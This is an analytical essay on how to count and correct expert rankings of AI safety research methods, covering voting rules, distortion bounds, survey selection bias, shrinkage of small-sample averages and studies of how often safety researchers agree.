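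Under instant-runoff voting, listing a further choice can't hurt an earlier one, but under the Borda count it can. If blanks score zero, experts can help their first choice by leaving the others off the ballot. Suppose the eight experts who put scalable oversight first list nothing else, while the other 22 submit full rankings. D loses the 24 points that the eight had given it for second place, and scalable oversight wins by 67 to 64. If the four experts who favour D also list only their first choice, scalable oversight loses four points and D wins by 64 to 63.

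*Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* reaches the same conclusion for rules that elect several winners by Borda points. Scoring blanks as zero encourages voters to leave out candidates they dislike, and sharing the leftover points removes much of that incentive. With sharing, each of the eight short ballots in the example would still give D one and a half points, and D would win 76–67. But the eight voters could rank every method and put D last, which would again give B a 67–64 win. No convention for blanks can prevent that.

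Head-to-head counting has the same weakness. If the eight experts rank B, C, E, A, D, interpretability (A) then beats D by 18 to 12. Scalable oversight (B) beats A by 20 to 10, so under Schulze's rule the chain from B to A to D has a strength of 18, which exceeds D's 17 votes against B. B therefore wins, although the head-to-head result between B and D hasn't changed. Under instant-runoff voting, the eight can't help B by moving D down.

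How much this matters depends on the panel. Eight people who don't confer are unlikely to carry out a full-scale manoeuvre in a one-off survey, but an honest short ballot can have the same effect. An oversight researcher who lists only oversight because she feels unqualified to judge the rest also takes three points from D. The organisers cannot tell her ballot from a tactical one, and a Borda count that scores blanks as zero rewards both. When experts have money or careers at stake and may list as few methods as they like, the protection that elimination gives to later choices is a real advantage, but it has to be weighed against the early removal of widely liked methods such as D.

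### Experiments that count the same ballots in different ways

No counting rule can correct a panel whose members mostly share the same mistake. Surprisingly popular voting is meant to get round this by also asking each person to predict how the others will answer, then picking the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60 per cent wrongly say yes and expect 90 per cent of people to say the same. The other 40 per cent know it isn't but realise the mistake is common, so they expect 60 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is 78 per cent, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and the method picks "no".

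In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on short and full rankings. They recruited 720 Mechanical Turk workers and wrote 60 questions, each asking people to order four countries by population, four films by earnings or four paintings by auction price. Some workers named only the top item and others ranked all four. Within each group, some also predicted either the most common first choice or the most common order. This made six formats, and each question received 20 answers in each format.

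The votes alone and the predictions alone were each about as accurate as guessing, but combining them gave much better results. When workers ranked all four items and predicted the others' ranking, surprisingly popular voting beat plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and instant-runoff voting, even though those rules used three times as many ballots. Combining a one-name vote with a predicted ranking also worked better than combining a full ranking with a one-name prediction, although both took people about the same time. If a survey has room for only one long question, it might therefore be more useful to ask experts to predict the others' ranking than to give their own.

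In their 2024 follow-up, Hosseini and colleagues came closer to the problem of a long list, with 36 items in each subject. They asked 432 workers questions that each showed only five of the items. They combined the partial answers in two new ways, using the predictions either within each group of five or after merging the groups. Both methods beat Borda, Copeland and maximin, but Schulze's rule, which used no predictions, did as well as the weaker of the two. With the stronger method, an unordered choice of two items with an unordered prediction was as accurate as full rankings of the five. This is encouraging for short ballots, but the researchers chose each group of five by spacing the items evenly along the correct ranking. Organisers of a safety survey don't have the correct ranking, so they would have to form the groups at random.

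Twenty answers per question is about the size of an expert panel, which makes the 2021 result more relevant than most crowd studies. The method has two settings that turn ordered predictions into probabilities. The researchers tuned these on questions with known answers, which safety surveys lack, but the follow-up found that nearly any reasonable values worked. The greater doubt is about the voters, because the method assumes that people who know better also know they are in the minority. Among AI safety experts, a group with an eccentric theory may also know that nobody else agrees with it, and the method could promote its favourite for the same reason that it promotes the right capital of Pennsylvania. Such groups are presumably rare on the dozens of factual questions that the experiments averaged over, whereas a panel has only one question and no known answer to check the result against.

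#### Language models as voters

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between elimination and the other rules. Six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions, and each model then ranked all six answers without labels showing which model wrote them. The researchers combined each set of six rankings by eight different rules and measured the correlation between each result and the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The table gives the average correlation for individual questions.

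| Questions | Kemeny | Copeland | Borda | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| University subjects | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Creative writing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.11 |

Gao and colleagues recommend Kemeny's rule. Its lead over Copeland and Borda is consistent but small, between 0.03 and 0.08, while results for single questions vary by several tenths. Another rule did slightly better on the programming questions, and a second table gives noticeably different values for the general reasoning questions, 0.44 for Kemeny and 0.41 for Borda. The Arena order also comes from head-to-head votes, which may favour rules that also compare items in pairs.

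The gap between elimination and the other methods is much larger, and part of it is probably real. With six voters and six candidates, most first-place totals are 0, 1 or 2, so tie-breaking decides many of the removals. The models also tended to favour their own answers. On the general questions, one ranked itself 3.0 on average, while the others ranked it 3.9. If every voter puts its own entry first, elimination starts with a six-way tie. Expert panels can come close to this when the list includes each member's own research area.

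Still, the figures for elimination are too low to accept. Random removals should push the correlation towards zero, not below it, so the negative averages suggest a systematic tie-break or an error in the calculation. On a set of school mathematics questions, the reported average for elimination is 0.57, but a quarter of the values lie below 0.15, half below 0.43, three-quarters below 0.55, and none exceeds 0.74. Values distributed like that can average at most about 0.47. The experiment supports avoiding elimination in panels with about as many voters as candidates, but it doesn't reliably measure how much harm elimination does.

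Another of their tests used incomplete ballots. Six other models each ranked only three answers instead of six, and Kemeny's rule matched the human order almost as well as before on all four sets of questions. This doesn't show that a top-3 ballot is enough, because the researchers chose which three answers each model saw, using a design that linked all six answers through overlapping groups, so the gaps were unrelated to quality. On a top-3 ballot, the expert leaves out the methods she likes least or knows least. The result is a good argument for assigning each expert a few methods to rank, particularly when the list is too long for anyone to read properly.

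#### Schulze against Bradley–Terry

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules that both use the whole ballot. On its public website, AI agents debate on behalf of users. Each agent writes statements that the group might adopt and ranks the whole pool, and Schulze's rule picks the winner. For ten debates, the researchers also applied a Bradley–Terry model to the same rankings. Two language models then judged whether the winning statements represented the participants better than a statement that a single model had written from the same opinions. They also rated how specific the winning statements were as a basis for policy, from 1 to 5.

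| Measure | Judge | Schulze | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants represented better | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Share of participants represented better | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Specificity | GPT-5.4 mini | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Specificity | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Both judges scored Schulze's rule 0.05 higher than Bradley–Terry on representation and 0.1 lower on specificity. With ten debates, differences of that size could easily be chance, and the two judges' scores for the same statements differ by 0.31. Low and colleagues conclude that the choice between these two rules is not what makes a statement representative or specific. An organiser choosing between them for a safety panel can reasonably pick the one whose result is easier to explain.

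Their treatment of gaps may be more useful to a panel than the comparison. New statements can arrive after an agent has ranked the pool, and Schulze's rule as they use it needs complete rankings, so the website inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agent next looks at it. That is sensible when an item is unranked because nobody has read it yet. But when a researcher has read the whole list and chosen her top three, the middle is too high for the methods she left out. A survey that records which methods each expert has read could place the unread ones in the middle of that expert's ballot and the read but unlisted ones lower.

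## How the choice of experts and candidates distorts the ranking

Even with a good counting rule and a record of which methods each expert has read, a survey could produce a ranking that most of the field would reject, because the rule counts only the ballots that come in. Selection distortion is the difference between the survey's ranking and the ranking that complete answers from the whole expert community would give. It has four sources.

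- Who answers. The experts who reply may hold different views from those who don't.
- What the list contains. A method that the organisers leave out cannot win, and one that they divide into parts may lose support or gain extra places.
- What each expert sees. If experts choose which methods to judge, different groups judge different methods.
- How the organisers pick winners. At the top of a long list of uncertain averages, some methods are there partly by luck.

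Nobody can measure the whole gap, because the complete answers don't exist. But published surveys contain enough detail to show some of its parts.

### Distortion in voting theory

Voting theorists use "distortion" in a different sense. According to *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 to measure how much a group can lose because its voting rule has only limited information about preferences. Rankings, for instance, don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose eleven experts each divide one unit of benefit between methods X and Y. Six give X 0.51 and Y 0.49, while the other five give Y everything. X wins the vote by 6 to 5, but its total benefit is 3.06 against 7.94 for Y. A voting rule's distortion is the largest ratio of the best option's total benefit to the winner's that could arise from any ballots.

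*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) compares two versions of distortion. The utilitarian version gives each voter one unit of benefit to divide among the candidates, as in the example. The metric version places voters and candidates in a space and scores each candidate by its total distance from the voters, with lower being better. Suppose one expert prefers X, another prefers Y, and the rule picks X. If the second expert is at Y, two steps from X, and the first is halfway between X and Y, the total distance is 3 for X and 1 for Y. The ratio is 3, and no rule that avoids lotteries can guarantee a lower one, even with full rankings.

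Short ballots weaken the guarantee. In *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, Sun and Zhu (2026) give the lowest worst-case distortion that can be guaranteed with n candidates as 2n − 1 at ballot length 1, and prove that it is n − 1 at length 2 when there are at least six candidates. For five candidates at length 2, it is √17, or about 4.1. At length k it is at least (2n − k)/k, and never below 3. Longer ballots cannot raise it above the value for length 2, because the organisers could ignore the extra places.

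| Candidates | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 4.1 | 3 to 4.1 | 3 |
| 24 | 47 | 23 | 15 to 23 | 3 |
| 105 | 209 | 104 | 69 to 104 | 3 |

*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) proves another upper limit, 6n/k + 1, which is lower than the value for length 2 only when ballots have about seven or more places.

Sun and Zhu also have a formula for one particular set of ballots with up to two names. If w is the winner, its worst case is

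1 + 2 × the larger of (1 − t)/t and the highest value of (1 − p)/(1 − f) against any rival.

Here t is the share of voters who list w, p is the share whose ballots place w above the rival, and f is the share who put the rival first. In the thirty-expert example at length 2, 25 experts list dangerous-capability evaluations (D), so the first fraction is 5/25 = 0.2. D's most difficult rival is interpretability (A). Fifteen experts place D above A and ten put A first, which gives (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.75. The worst case for D is therefore 2.5. The worst case is 3.6 for scalable oversight (B), which wins the elimination count at that length, and 5 for A.

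In the utilitarian version, longer ballots improve the worst case by at most a constant factor if the rule doesn't use lotteries. Borodin, Halpern and colleagues cite proofs in *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* that electing the candidate with the most first places has a worst case of at most 1 + m(m − 1) for m candidates, and that no rule without lotteries can improve on the order of m², even with full rankings. They show that with lotteries and t places per ballot, the best achievable worst case is of the order of √m or m/t, whichever is larger. With 24 methods, five places would therefore be about as good as a full ranking, apart from constant factors. Gkatzelis and colleagues add that with short ballots, a rule without lotteries usually cannot come close to the best guarantee in both versions at once.

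These guarantees cover worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. They also measure benefit or cost to the voters themselves, so they suit ballots that express preferences better than ballots that estimate what will work. Most importantly, they assume that everyone whose opinion matters has voted and that every relevant candidate was on the ballot. Selection distortion occurs when those assumptions fail, and it can be large even if the panel's voting rule has the best possible guarantee.

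### An expert survey of 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Expert Survey* in May 2025. Its team based the list of research areas on an existing review of safety problems in language models, then revised it after consulting about 15 experts. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories. It covered only technical work on or around the model, which excluded governance. Respondents later suggested 16 more research directions, which the team took as a sign that the list was incomplete.

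The team found experts mainly by looking up the papers that best represented each area and inviting their first authors and some co-authors. They found others through literature searches and recommendations. They invited 470 people in December 2024 and, after seeing which categories had few answers, another 45 in February 2025. Of these 515 people, 53 rated at least one area, which is 10.3 per cent, although the report gives 10.6. The team says experts may have forwarded the survey to others, in which case the true response rate is even lower.

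Each expert chose one or more categories that matched her expertise and then saw every area in them, in random order, with a short description. For each area, she could rate her agreement with two statements on a five-point scale.

- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

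Experts could also answer "I don't know" or skip an area. The team collected 546 assessments, about ten per expert and five per area. They dropped 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either question and ranked the other 76 by a "promise" score, the mean importance multiplied by the mean tractability, with a maximum of 25.

IAPS's summary of the survey recommends that Congress and federal agencies consider funding the most promising areas directly. The full report warns that the sample is small and that readers should treat the results as directional.

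#### The missing nine-tenths

Only 53 of the 515 people surveyed responded, so the opinions of those who did not could outweigh the responses. Suppose all 53 respondents had rated an area and given it 4.5 on average, while the other 462 would have given it 3.5. The average for all 515 would be 3.6. The published data cannot show whether the gap was this large or close to zero.

The 515 were themselves a selected group, and people who write papers on a safety topic probably believe in it more than other AI researchers do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that research on alignment and catastrophic risks often meets scepticism, even from experts. Of the 43 IAPS survey respondents who described their background, 84 per cent gave machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7 per cent gave policy or governance.

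Because experts rated their own fields, they may also have favoured their own work. The team hoped that this bias would at least be similar across areas, since everyone was asked to do the same. That seems optimistic, because people's enthusiasm for their own work probably varies by field. The survey was anonymous, so the team could not check. But some results count against simple self-promotion. The few experts who rated the theory of deep learning gave it some of the lowest scores on the list, including 2 out of 5 for the importance of two of its areas.

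A more definite problem is that each group of experts rated a different part of the list. Every multi-agent area, covering the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, ranked in the top 30, which the report interprets as a sign of growing concern. But only six or seven experts rated the importance of these areas, and they had chosen the category themselves. The other 46 or so may or may not share their concern. The report also calls it a strong signal that 52 of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable, but most researchers asked about their own fields would probably find at least one.

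### Are the gaps random?

The case for short ballots assumes that missing answers are missing at random, so that the opinions experts gave are a fair guide to the ones they did not give. This assumption would be fairly safe for ranked lists if every expert knew every method. An expert with three places would then leave out only methods she liked less, and a statistical model can use that. The assumption fails when experts leave out methods because they don't know them.

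For the IAPS survey, the team invited roughly equal numbers of experts for each category, but some categories received far fewer answers than others. Five categories lost all their areas because too few people rated them: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. These make up 24 of the 29 dropped areas. The other five include evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. A related area, evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, came second overall with three ratings on each question. If one of those three experts had skipped it, it would have been dropped too. A reader who sees only the final table could easily mistake a missing area for an unimportant one.

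On a short ballot, a method loses votes when experts haven't heard of it. Suppose thirty experts each name their top three of ten methods. Six know a new method, and all six name it. Twenty-eight know another method, and 12 of them name it. The better-known method wins 12 to 6, although 43 per cent of those who know it chose it, compared with 100 per cent for the new one. Such a count would be a bad way to find promising methods that few people have heard of.

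Averaging ratings has the opposite problem, because the 24 experts who don't know the new method are left out of its average. The other six may know it best, but they may also have invented it or chosen to work on it. So a new or niche method tends to rank too low in a count of short ballots and may rank too high in a survey like IAPS's. Neither format shows what the 24 would think of the method if they spent a day reading about it.

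### A survey at an invitation-only summit

In 2026, the choice of respondents caused a public dispute. The organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risks (threats of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future) asked attendees beforehand how the community should divide its resources. The results cover the 59 people, described as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, who agreed to have their answers published.

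In one question, respondents could pick up to three of 14 fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, picked by 15 per cent of the 58 people who answered. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21 per cent would have picked each field. Preventing people from using AI to seize power had the highest average of the risk categories, +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

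A critic on an online forum objected to how the organisers reached this result. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a cluster of ideas, then given them a reading list in which prominent members of that cluster argued for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans. The critic also objected that the organisers then polled this group and presented its answers as what leaders in the field agree on. The critic guessed the invitees represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject.

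The organiser who replied accepted that the summit selected for people concerned about existential risk, since that was its topic, and that some people had seen the agenda and memos before answering. But the organisers highlighted particular memos only at the start and soon switched to ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos arguing for more attention to human takeovers received many votes, while some highlighted memos received fewer. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading anything, but did not have full data on this. Comparing early and late answers might help settle the point.

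Another commenter listed five groups that the summit might have missed, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The commenter suggested asking whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

The survey contains the best evidence that who was invited affected the results. On the question of preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources. Respondents who expected AI that could do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. A somewhat different mix of guests could therefore have made the average positive.

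The reading list is harder to judge. Expert panels normally read arguments before voting, and Delphi studies depend on it, but this distorts the ranking if one side chose most of the reading. Either way, the low rank of technical research is weak evidence that respondents thought little of it. They were asked where extra resources should go, so someone could consider technical research essential but already well funded.

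### The top of a noisy list

When organisers pick the highest scores from a long list with few ratings, an item can come first because a handful of experts rated it highly. In the IAPS ranking, forecasting how new capabilities emerge as models grow came first with a score of 21.25, based on an average importance of 5.00 from three experts and an average tractability of 4.25 from four. Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, came fourth with 19.70. Its averages were 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, each from nine experts.

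Top marks from three experts are much less remarkable than top marks from nine, particularly when 76 areas are being compared. If a fourth expert had rated the winning area 3 for importance, its score would have dropped to 19.1, below the score for oversight of agents.

Luck can move a method to the top or bottom of a ranking, especially when few experts rate it. Suppose all 76 areas had the same true average and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring the scale's upper limit of 5, the highest-rated area would be about 1.4 points above the true average by luck alone if each area had three ratings, and about 0.8 points above if each had nine. Areas with the fewest ratings should therefore appear more often at the ends of the ranking than in the middle. In the IAPS survey, eight areas had only three importance ratings. Three of them finished in the top 12 and the other five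 in the bottom nine. Chance may not be the whole explanation, since four of those five low-ranked areas belong to one category, the general understanding of deep learning.

A standard correction, called shrinkage, pulls each average towards a typical value, and pulls it further when there are fewer ratings. One way to do this is to add some imaginary raters who all give the typical score. With three of them giving 3.5, the corrected average for n real ratings is

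(n × average + 3 × 3.5) / (n + 3).

The winning area's average importance falls from 5.00 to 25.5/6 = 4.25 and its average tractability from 4.25 to 27.5/7 = 3.93, which gives a score of 16.7. Oversight of agents now averages 52.5/12 = 4.38 for importance and 48.5/12 = 4.04 for tractability, so its score is 17.7 and it ranks above the former winner.

The value of 3.5 is only illustrative. The last column instead uses the survey's averages over all ratings of the 76 areas, which are 3.86 for importance and 3.55 for tractability.

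| Area | Ratings for importance and tractability | Published score | Pulled towards 3.5 | Pulled towards the survey's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new capabilities | 3 and 4 | 21.25 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 3 and 3 | 20.22 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Evaluating deception and persuasion | 4 and 4 | 20.19 | 16.6 | 17.3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 9 and 9 | 19.70 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
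| Cyber evaluations | 4 and 4 | 19.13 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 and 16 | 18.59 | 17.5 | 17.8 |

Oversight of agents comes first with either value, and detecting hidden capabilities moves from sixth place to second. The number of imaginary raters also matters. With one, the published winner stays ahead of oversight, but with two it falls behind. In theory, the right number is the variance of individual ratings within an area divided by the variance of the areas' true averages. For example, it would be three if these variances were 1 and 1/3. The report gives variances only for the areas with the most and the least agreement, so readers can't calculate it. The correction does show that the ratings don't support a firm order among these six areas.

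### Dividing a method in two

Organisers must also decide whether interpretability is one method or several. In the thirty-expert example, suppose they split interpretability (A) into A1, the study of individual circuits in a model, and A2, the study of how a model's internal structure develops during training. The ten experts who favour interpretability still rank both above everything else, but five prefer A1 and five prefer A2. The other twenty rank both last.

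When interpretability was one entry on the list, it won at ballot length 1 with ten first places. Now that it is split into two entries, each has five and scalable oversight wins with eight, even though no expert's opinion of interpretability has changed. Voting theorists call this vote splitting.

At longer ballot lengths, an elimination count repairs the damage.

| Ballot length | A1 | A2 | B | C | After one half goes out | Winner |
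|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 7 | A 10, B 9, C 7 | B, as before |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 11 | A 10, B 9, C 11 | C, as before |

The first totals are the counts after data filtering (E) and dangerous-capability evaluations (D) are eliminated. When either half of interpretability (A) is eliminated, its five ballots move to the other half, and the count continues as if nobody had divided A. This works only if the ballot has room for all the parts. If the organisers had divided A into five parts, a top-3 ballot might have been too short.

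Head-to-head counting has a different weakness. At length 2, D originally beat B by 17 to 13, and ten of D's votes came from ballots that listed A and then D. After A is split, those ballots list A1 and A2, leaving no room for D. B now beats D by 13 to 7 and also beats every other method, so it becomes the pairwise winner. Splitting A, which came last on the full rankings, has therefore changed which of the other methods wins.

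Ratings don't split in this way, but dividing a popular topic gives it more places near the top. The IAPS report emphasises that six of the ten most promising areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Its list has separate entries for chemical and biological evaluations, deception, and cyberattacks, and another for measuring cyber threats, which came ninth. If the team had combined some of these, the top ten would have had fewer evaluations, so the count of six partly reflects how the team divided the list.

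### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to stop experts from choosing what they judge is to assign methods at random. If each of IAPS's 53 experts had rated ten random areas, the survey would have collected about as many ratings as it did, spread across the entire list. But many would have come from experts outside the relevant field, and if they answered "I don't know", the same gaps would remain. Getting ten ratings for each of the 105 areas would still have taken 105 experts rating ten areas each, and about 1,000 invitations at the survey's response rate.

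Random assignment alone doesn't give every research area equal exposure. If 53 experts each rate ten of 105 areas, about 11 areas would receive two or fewer ratings by chance. Organisers can avoid this by giving each new expert the areas with the fewest ratings so far, so that every area gets five or six. This takes little effort, but someone has to set up the software, and experts who leave halfway make the numbers uneven again.

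It also helps if each expert marks the methods she feels able to judge. The IAPS report suggests recording respondents' areas of expertise and using them in the analysis, so that readers could compare how insiders and outsiders rate the same field. If both groups rate a field highly, self-interest is less likely to explain the high ratings. Asking about expertise makes the survey longer, though, and people may overestimate their own knowledge. Answers about a narrow field could also identify the expert who gave them.

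Weighting corrects for groups that are too large or too small among the respondents. Suppose the ten experts who favour interpretability are a third of the panel but only a sixth of the field. Counting each of them as 0.4 of a vote gives them four votes out of 24, the right share. At ballot length 1, interpretability then loses to scalable oversight by 4 to 8. But the organisers have to know what the whole field looks like, and there is no agreed list of AI safety experts or their views. The decision whether to count the sceptics whom Field mentions as part of the field may determine the result. Weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody invited, because there are no responses from it to weight.

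A random sample of experts would avoid much of this. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* proves that a random sample of voters can come close to the best worst-case guarantee of 3. The number of voters needed grows with the number of candidates and the precision required, whatever the distribution of opinions. The guarantee is for full rankings, and it doesn't cover organisers who invite experts at random but hear back from only a tenth of them, because those who reply aren't a random sample. Paying experts, which IAPS is considering for future surveys, would help if it persuaded the reluctant ones to answer, but senior researchers may not care about a small fee.

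The last remedy is to redraw the panel at random many times and recount, as in the studies of ballot length. Using the thirty experts' full rankings, D would beat B in about 71 per cent of redrawn panels, tie in about 11 per cent and lose in about 18 per cent. Publishing these figures takes little effort and would discourage funders from reading too much into D's four-vote lead. The organisers should redraw experts rather than individual ratings, because one person's answers tend to be correlated.

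However, resampling misses the uncertainty in the importance score of the IAPS ranking's top area, where it matters most. All three experts who rated that area's importance gave it 5, so every redrawn panel that includes any of them also gives it 5.00. Shrinkage handles this case better. Neither method can show how the 462 people who didn't reply would have answered.

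## Do expert rankings pick out methods that work?

Even a ranking free of selection distortion would only show what experts think. A funder would also need to know whether they are right about which methods work. Experts may agree with one another and know what their colleagues think, and still be wrong. Studies of AI safety researchers have measured their agreement and their knowledge of colleagues' views, but the evidence on accuracy comes mostly from neighbouring areas of AI research and from social science.

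### How often safety researchers agree

The most careful measurement of agreement comes from TASTE, a benchmark of safety proposals that Baig and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers read each set of three, gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence in the set as weak, medium or strong.

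The four researchers then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each could revise her scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the scores of the other pair. That pair had not heard her discussion, so persuasion within a pair could not raise the measured agreement. Random choices would agree half the time.

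| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Comparisons | Agreement after discussion | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 123 | 46% | 114 |
| Medium | 49% | 171 | 42% | 174 |
| Strong | 59% | 76 | 68% | 65 |
| Any | 53% | 370 | 49% | 353 |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. After discussion, agreement over all the comparisons fell to 49 per cent. Only the strongly confident judgements made after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance, at 68 per cent, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

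Agreement rose further, to 83 per cent, when a researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but there were very few such comparisons. Baig and colleagues give the number as 18 in their text and 19 in their chart. If 15 of 18 comparisons agreed, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 61 to 94 per cent, even if the comparisons were independent.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. For each pair, one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and had placed the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77 per cent. They drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. They also give a more conventional estimate of 83 per cent, which uses only the 50 pairs where another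 researcher had scored both proposals. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, and nearly all the others were within the range that guessing could produce.

#### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
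| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the research question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text, an unclear brief and unfamiliar earlier work account for 37 per cent of the disagreement. Clearer proposals or a short conversation could remove much of that. Experts who rank methods by name alone in a survey have no chance to find out when they mean different things by the same name. Experts who disagree about how well a technique will generalise are making different estimates, which an experiment could in principle settle, but no experiment would settle how much weight novelty deserves against tractability.

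#### What the filters leave out

The 77 per cent applies to pairs that at least one confident researcher considered far apart. A funder with a fixed budget can't discard the close calls, because the last few grants depend on them. For those choices, the 53 per cent from the unfiltered first judgements may be a better guide.

The benchmark also drew its ten judges from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues warn that they may not represent other safety researchers. The judges sometimes rated proposals outside their specialities. A model wrote every proposal, mostly from questions derived from human proposals in three areas: scalable oversight, controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and deliberately building misaligned models as examples. Agreement could differ on a list that compared interpretability with evaluations.

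Agreement also limits how accurate experts can be on average. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers agree on 53 per cent of pairs. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy is therefore 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent if they are always right when they agree, and 23.5 per cent if they are always wrong when they agree. With 77 per cent agreement, the limits are 88.5 and 11.5 per cent. Higher agreement allows higher accuracy, but also more shared mistakes.

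### What researchers know about their own field

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio is an organisation that favours neglected approaches to alignment. Nearly all participants came through a post on LessWrong, an online forum. They rated statements on a five-point scale, first giving their own opinion and later predicting the community's.

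The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on current models, such as reducing deception. They were less keen on having AI systems solve alignment, and least keen on theoretical approaches. Their predictions matched this order well.

Respondents were much worse at predicting some other opinions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also expected the community to consider alignment research incompatible with advancing AI capabilities, but most respondents disagreed. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence above other qualities. The popularity of a research direction may be easier to observe than private opinions because it shows in papers, grants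 and job advertisements.

Accurate predictions of colleagues' opinions are weak evidence about which methods work. A researcher who has noticed how many papers there are on interpretability can predict that her colleagues like it, whether or not it will ever make a model safer. If everyone learned what is promising from the same few sources, they would predict one another very well and share any mistakes in those sources. Respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well, so their favourites were the best of a set they considered inadequate.

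Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer tangible, prestigious results in the short term. The survey didn't test this explanation, which suits an organisation that wants to fund neglected ideas. They also caution that the ranking reflects the views of a particular set of current researchers and doesn't mean everyone should abandon theory.

Surprisingly popular voting picks the answer that more people choose than the group predicted. When predictions roughly match opinions, as they do here, no answer stands out, so the method can't correct a shared mistake.

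### Predicting which AI experiment will succeed

Some AI research has clear results, so we can check whether experts can predict them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. They asked 25 experts, five for each of five topics including alignment, which idea in each pair had done better on most of the tests in the paper. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two-thirds had published on their topic.

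The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, as one would expect if the individual experts were close to guessing. Wen and colleagues also report 60 per cent for the best expert on each topic, but they chose the best experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would average about 69 per cent. The 60 per cent is therefore not evidence that each topic had one expert who could forecast the results, though the 69 per cent would be lower if the experts' guesses resembled one another.

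Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the agreement between reviewers at a leading AI conference, but each expert's own vote counted towards the majority, so five people voting at random would agree with their own majority about 69 per cent of the time. The experts agreed a little more often than chance, and they were right no more often than chance.

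The test was small and probably hard. With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 63 per cent. Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as a challenging subset, and nine minutes is less than a grant reviewer might spend. Both ideas in each pair also came from published research, so the test didn't measure whether experts can tell a sound idea from a hopeless one, which may be easier.

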